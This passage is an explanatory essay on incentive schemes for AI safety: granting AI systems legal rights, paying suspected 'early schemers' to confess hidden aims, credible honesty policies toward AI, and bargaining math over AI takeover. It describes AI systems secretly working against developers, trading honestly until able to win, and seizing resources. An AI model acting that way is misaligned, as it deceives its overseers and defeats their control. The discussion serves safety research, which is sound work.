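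Salib and Goldstein cite evidence that trade promotes peace among people. Indian cities where Hindus and Muslims historically traded with each other have less religious violence today. In a randomised trial, Israelis who had the chance to trade Israeli and Palestinian shares became more likely to vote for peace. These findings make the general idea more plausible, but people who trade also share a biology and a need for physical safety, and an AI system might share neither.

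Even if trade is worth more than war, a side that expects an attack still does better to attack first. Salib and Goldstein therefore recommend granting the rights early, while people could still force AI systems to work for nothing. People would be sacrificing that advantage, so granting the rights would be a more convincing sign of peaceful intentions than a promise.

#### Why reputation would not be enough

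In *Peter Salib on AI Rights for Human Safety*, Filan asked why reputation alone, without legal rights, wouldn't be enough to support trade with AI systems. He pointed out that people rarely sue over small purchases, because suing costs more than the purchase, yet companies still behave well to avoid complaints.

Salib agreed that reputation is important but said it builds on law. If an AI system earned money under current law, its owner could take it, and the system could not complain to anyone. He asked Filan to imagine Apple trying to do business when anyone with its bank passwords could legally empty its accounts. Reputation works best in small communities whose members deal with one another repeatedly. Someone who pays a stranger $6,000 for a home battery also wants to be able to sue if it never arrives.

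This matters for any attempt to raise V, because an agent values future pay only if it expects to keep it. If a company promised an AI adviser generous rewards but could legally confiscate them, the promise might add nothing to what the adviser had to lose.

#### What the proposal depends on

Salib told Filan that the plan was far from a complete solution. If both sides can foresee a date when trade will stop being worthwhile, they face the usual last-round problem, and war may start immediately. Some prizes can't be shared, such as being the only dominant power. An AI that valued human suffering for its own sake would have little to trade for.

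People must also have something to sell, which Salib and Goldstein argue is possible even if AI systems are better at everything. If a tax lawyer who bills $1,000 an hour needs half an hour to do her own tax return, she loses $500 of work. She saves money by paying an accountant $300, even if the accountant is slower. Similarly, an AI short of computer chips might pay people to maintain its servers so that it could use its chips for something it valued more.

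If the AI were short of energy instead, it would have a reason to let people starve, because people need energy to live. Filan raised two further doubts, which Salib accepted. People's wages might be too low to live on, and explaining a job to a person might take the AI more effort than doing it itself.

Rights could also make a later conflict worse, if an AI used its earnings to become so powerful that it no longer needed peace. Salib and Goldstein would therefore deny AIs any right to copy themselves, improve their own abilities or keep their activities private. They would also make attacking less worthwhile for an AI. Even an unreliable off switch would help, and so would a system that crippled the production of advanced chips after an AI takeover.

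### Paying AI systems to be honest

A company might also pay an AI system to reveal a problem before a launch. Redwood Research's *Making deals with early schemers* discusses systems that secretly work against their developers but have little chance of taking over. Such a system might accept a reward for admitting its real aims or helping to stop a more dangerous successor.

Suppose an AI has a 2% chance of gaining 5,000 by rebelling, and expects its developer to replace it if it does nothing. Rebelling is worth 100 to the AI, so a reward of slightly more than 100 should outweigh that. If the AI thinks there is only a 25% chance that the developer will deliver the reward, the reward has to be more than 400.

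The arrangement doesn't require the system to have feelings. In Transformer's *Making deals with AI sounds crazy. Is it?*, Alexa Pan of Redwood Research says the system only needs to act as though it can make deals. Even this may be too much to assume, given how badly one language model estimated its future fees in the Confidence Game.

A reward for confessing also gives harmless systems a reason to confess falsely. A reader commenting on *Making deals with early schemers* suggests giving some reward for an admission and a larger one for convincing evidence, but adds that a misaligned system may have no such evidence.

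#### Why would an AI believe the offer?

Developers often lie to AI systems to test them, and they control most of what a system sees. Forethought's *A draft honesty policy for credible communication with AI systems* points out that a system offered a deal could reasonably suspect another test. This suspicion comes partly from good safety work, since developers need tests that the system can't recognise.

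In Redwood Research's *Being honest with AIs*, Lukas Finnveden proposes that companies publish a policy stating when they will tell AI systems the truth. They would never lie about deals, and they would reserve a particular phrase to mark honest statements. They could still run deceptive tests without the phrase. The phrase is useful only if the system has reason to believe the company has never misused it, so a single lie could ruin many later offers.

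The source and timing of a reward matter too. Andresen, commenting on a plan to reward AI systems from the wealth of a future society, noted that a promise to spend other people's money is easy to make and therefore less convincing. *A taxonomy of barriers to trading with early misaligned AIs* recommends deals that both sides can complete soon and verify. An immediate payment avoids the problem of trust, but once the system has the payment, it no longer has that reward to lose. Such a payment can get one honest answer, but good conduct over many years requires a reward that the system still expects to receive.

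### When a system could simply take what it wants

All these schemes assume that the relationship can be worth more than betrayal. That may be impossible for a system strong enough to take over, because it could seize whatever people were offering it. Bulow and Rogoff made a similar point about borrowers who can keep the lender's money and no longer need to borrow.

Salib and Goldstein's bargaining example shows how quickly the share people must offer an AI to avoid war rises. If a war would destroy 20% of all resources and each side had an even chance of winning, each could expect 40% from fighting. Both would prefer a peaceful division that gave them more, such as half each. But if the AI had a 99% chance of winning and the war would destroy only 1%, it could expect 98% from fighting, so people would have to offer it nearly everything to keep the peace.

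Supporters of these deals largely accept this. According to *Linkpost making deals with early schemers*, systems powerful enough to take over probably wouldn't want a deal. Salib and Goldstein think granting or refusing rights would make no difference to a system with nothing to fear from people and nothing to gain from them. They expect such systems to be a long way off, because even an extremely capable AI may find trade useful. They may be right, but nobody can check this in advance, and the system may know its chances of taking over better than people do.

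Good conduct would not show that a system could be trusted, because one that expected to become stronger could trade honestly until it was able to win, like Sobel's patient enemy. If people can't rule this out, they have to stop the system from acquiring the power to take over, since no payment can reliably make it unwilling to use that power.

### What it costs to refuse

A company that took this danger seriously might refuse to let AI systems influence any important decision. But Salib and Goldstein's examples of what people could gain from trading with AI systems include new vaccines and a cure for a deadly cancer, and many people might die while the company waited.

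Suppose an AI adviser's help is worth 500 if it is honest, and its betrayal would cost 10,000. Using it is worthwhile on average if the chance of betrayal is below about 4.8%. If betrayal would cost 1,000,000, the chance has to be below about 0.05%. If we treat the possible loss as unlimited, no chance is low enough, and the rule forbids even trivial uses that might somehow contribute to a disaster. A workable cap therefore has to depend on what a particular system could do with a particular decision, which brings back the risk of underestimating the system.

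Very strict caps may also fail because companies abandon them. A developer that reviews every important decision by hand will be slower than a competitor that doesn't, and may lose customers and investors until it gives up the rule. Suppose the risk of disaster is 0.1% with a strict cap and 5% without a cap. If the developer has a 50% chance of dropping the strict cap, the overall risk is about 2.6%. A looser cap with a 1% risk and a 10% chance of being dropped would have an overall risk of 1.4%.

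The looser cap is safer in this example only because the strict one is so likely to collapse. If a law bound all competitors equally, the strict cap would be much easier to keep. Salib and Goldstein think a ban on building dangerous AI systems until researchers can make them safe might be wise, but they see political, practical and geopolitical obstacles to it. Rivalry between countries is probably the hardest to overcome, because a government that restrains its own companies can't be sure other governments will do the same.
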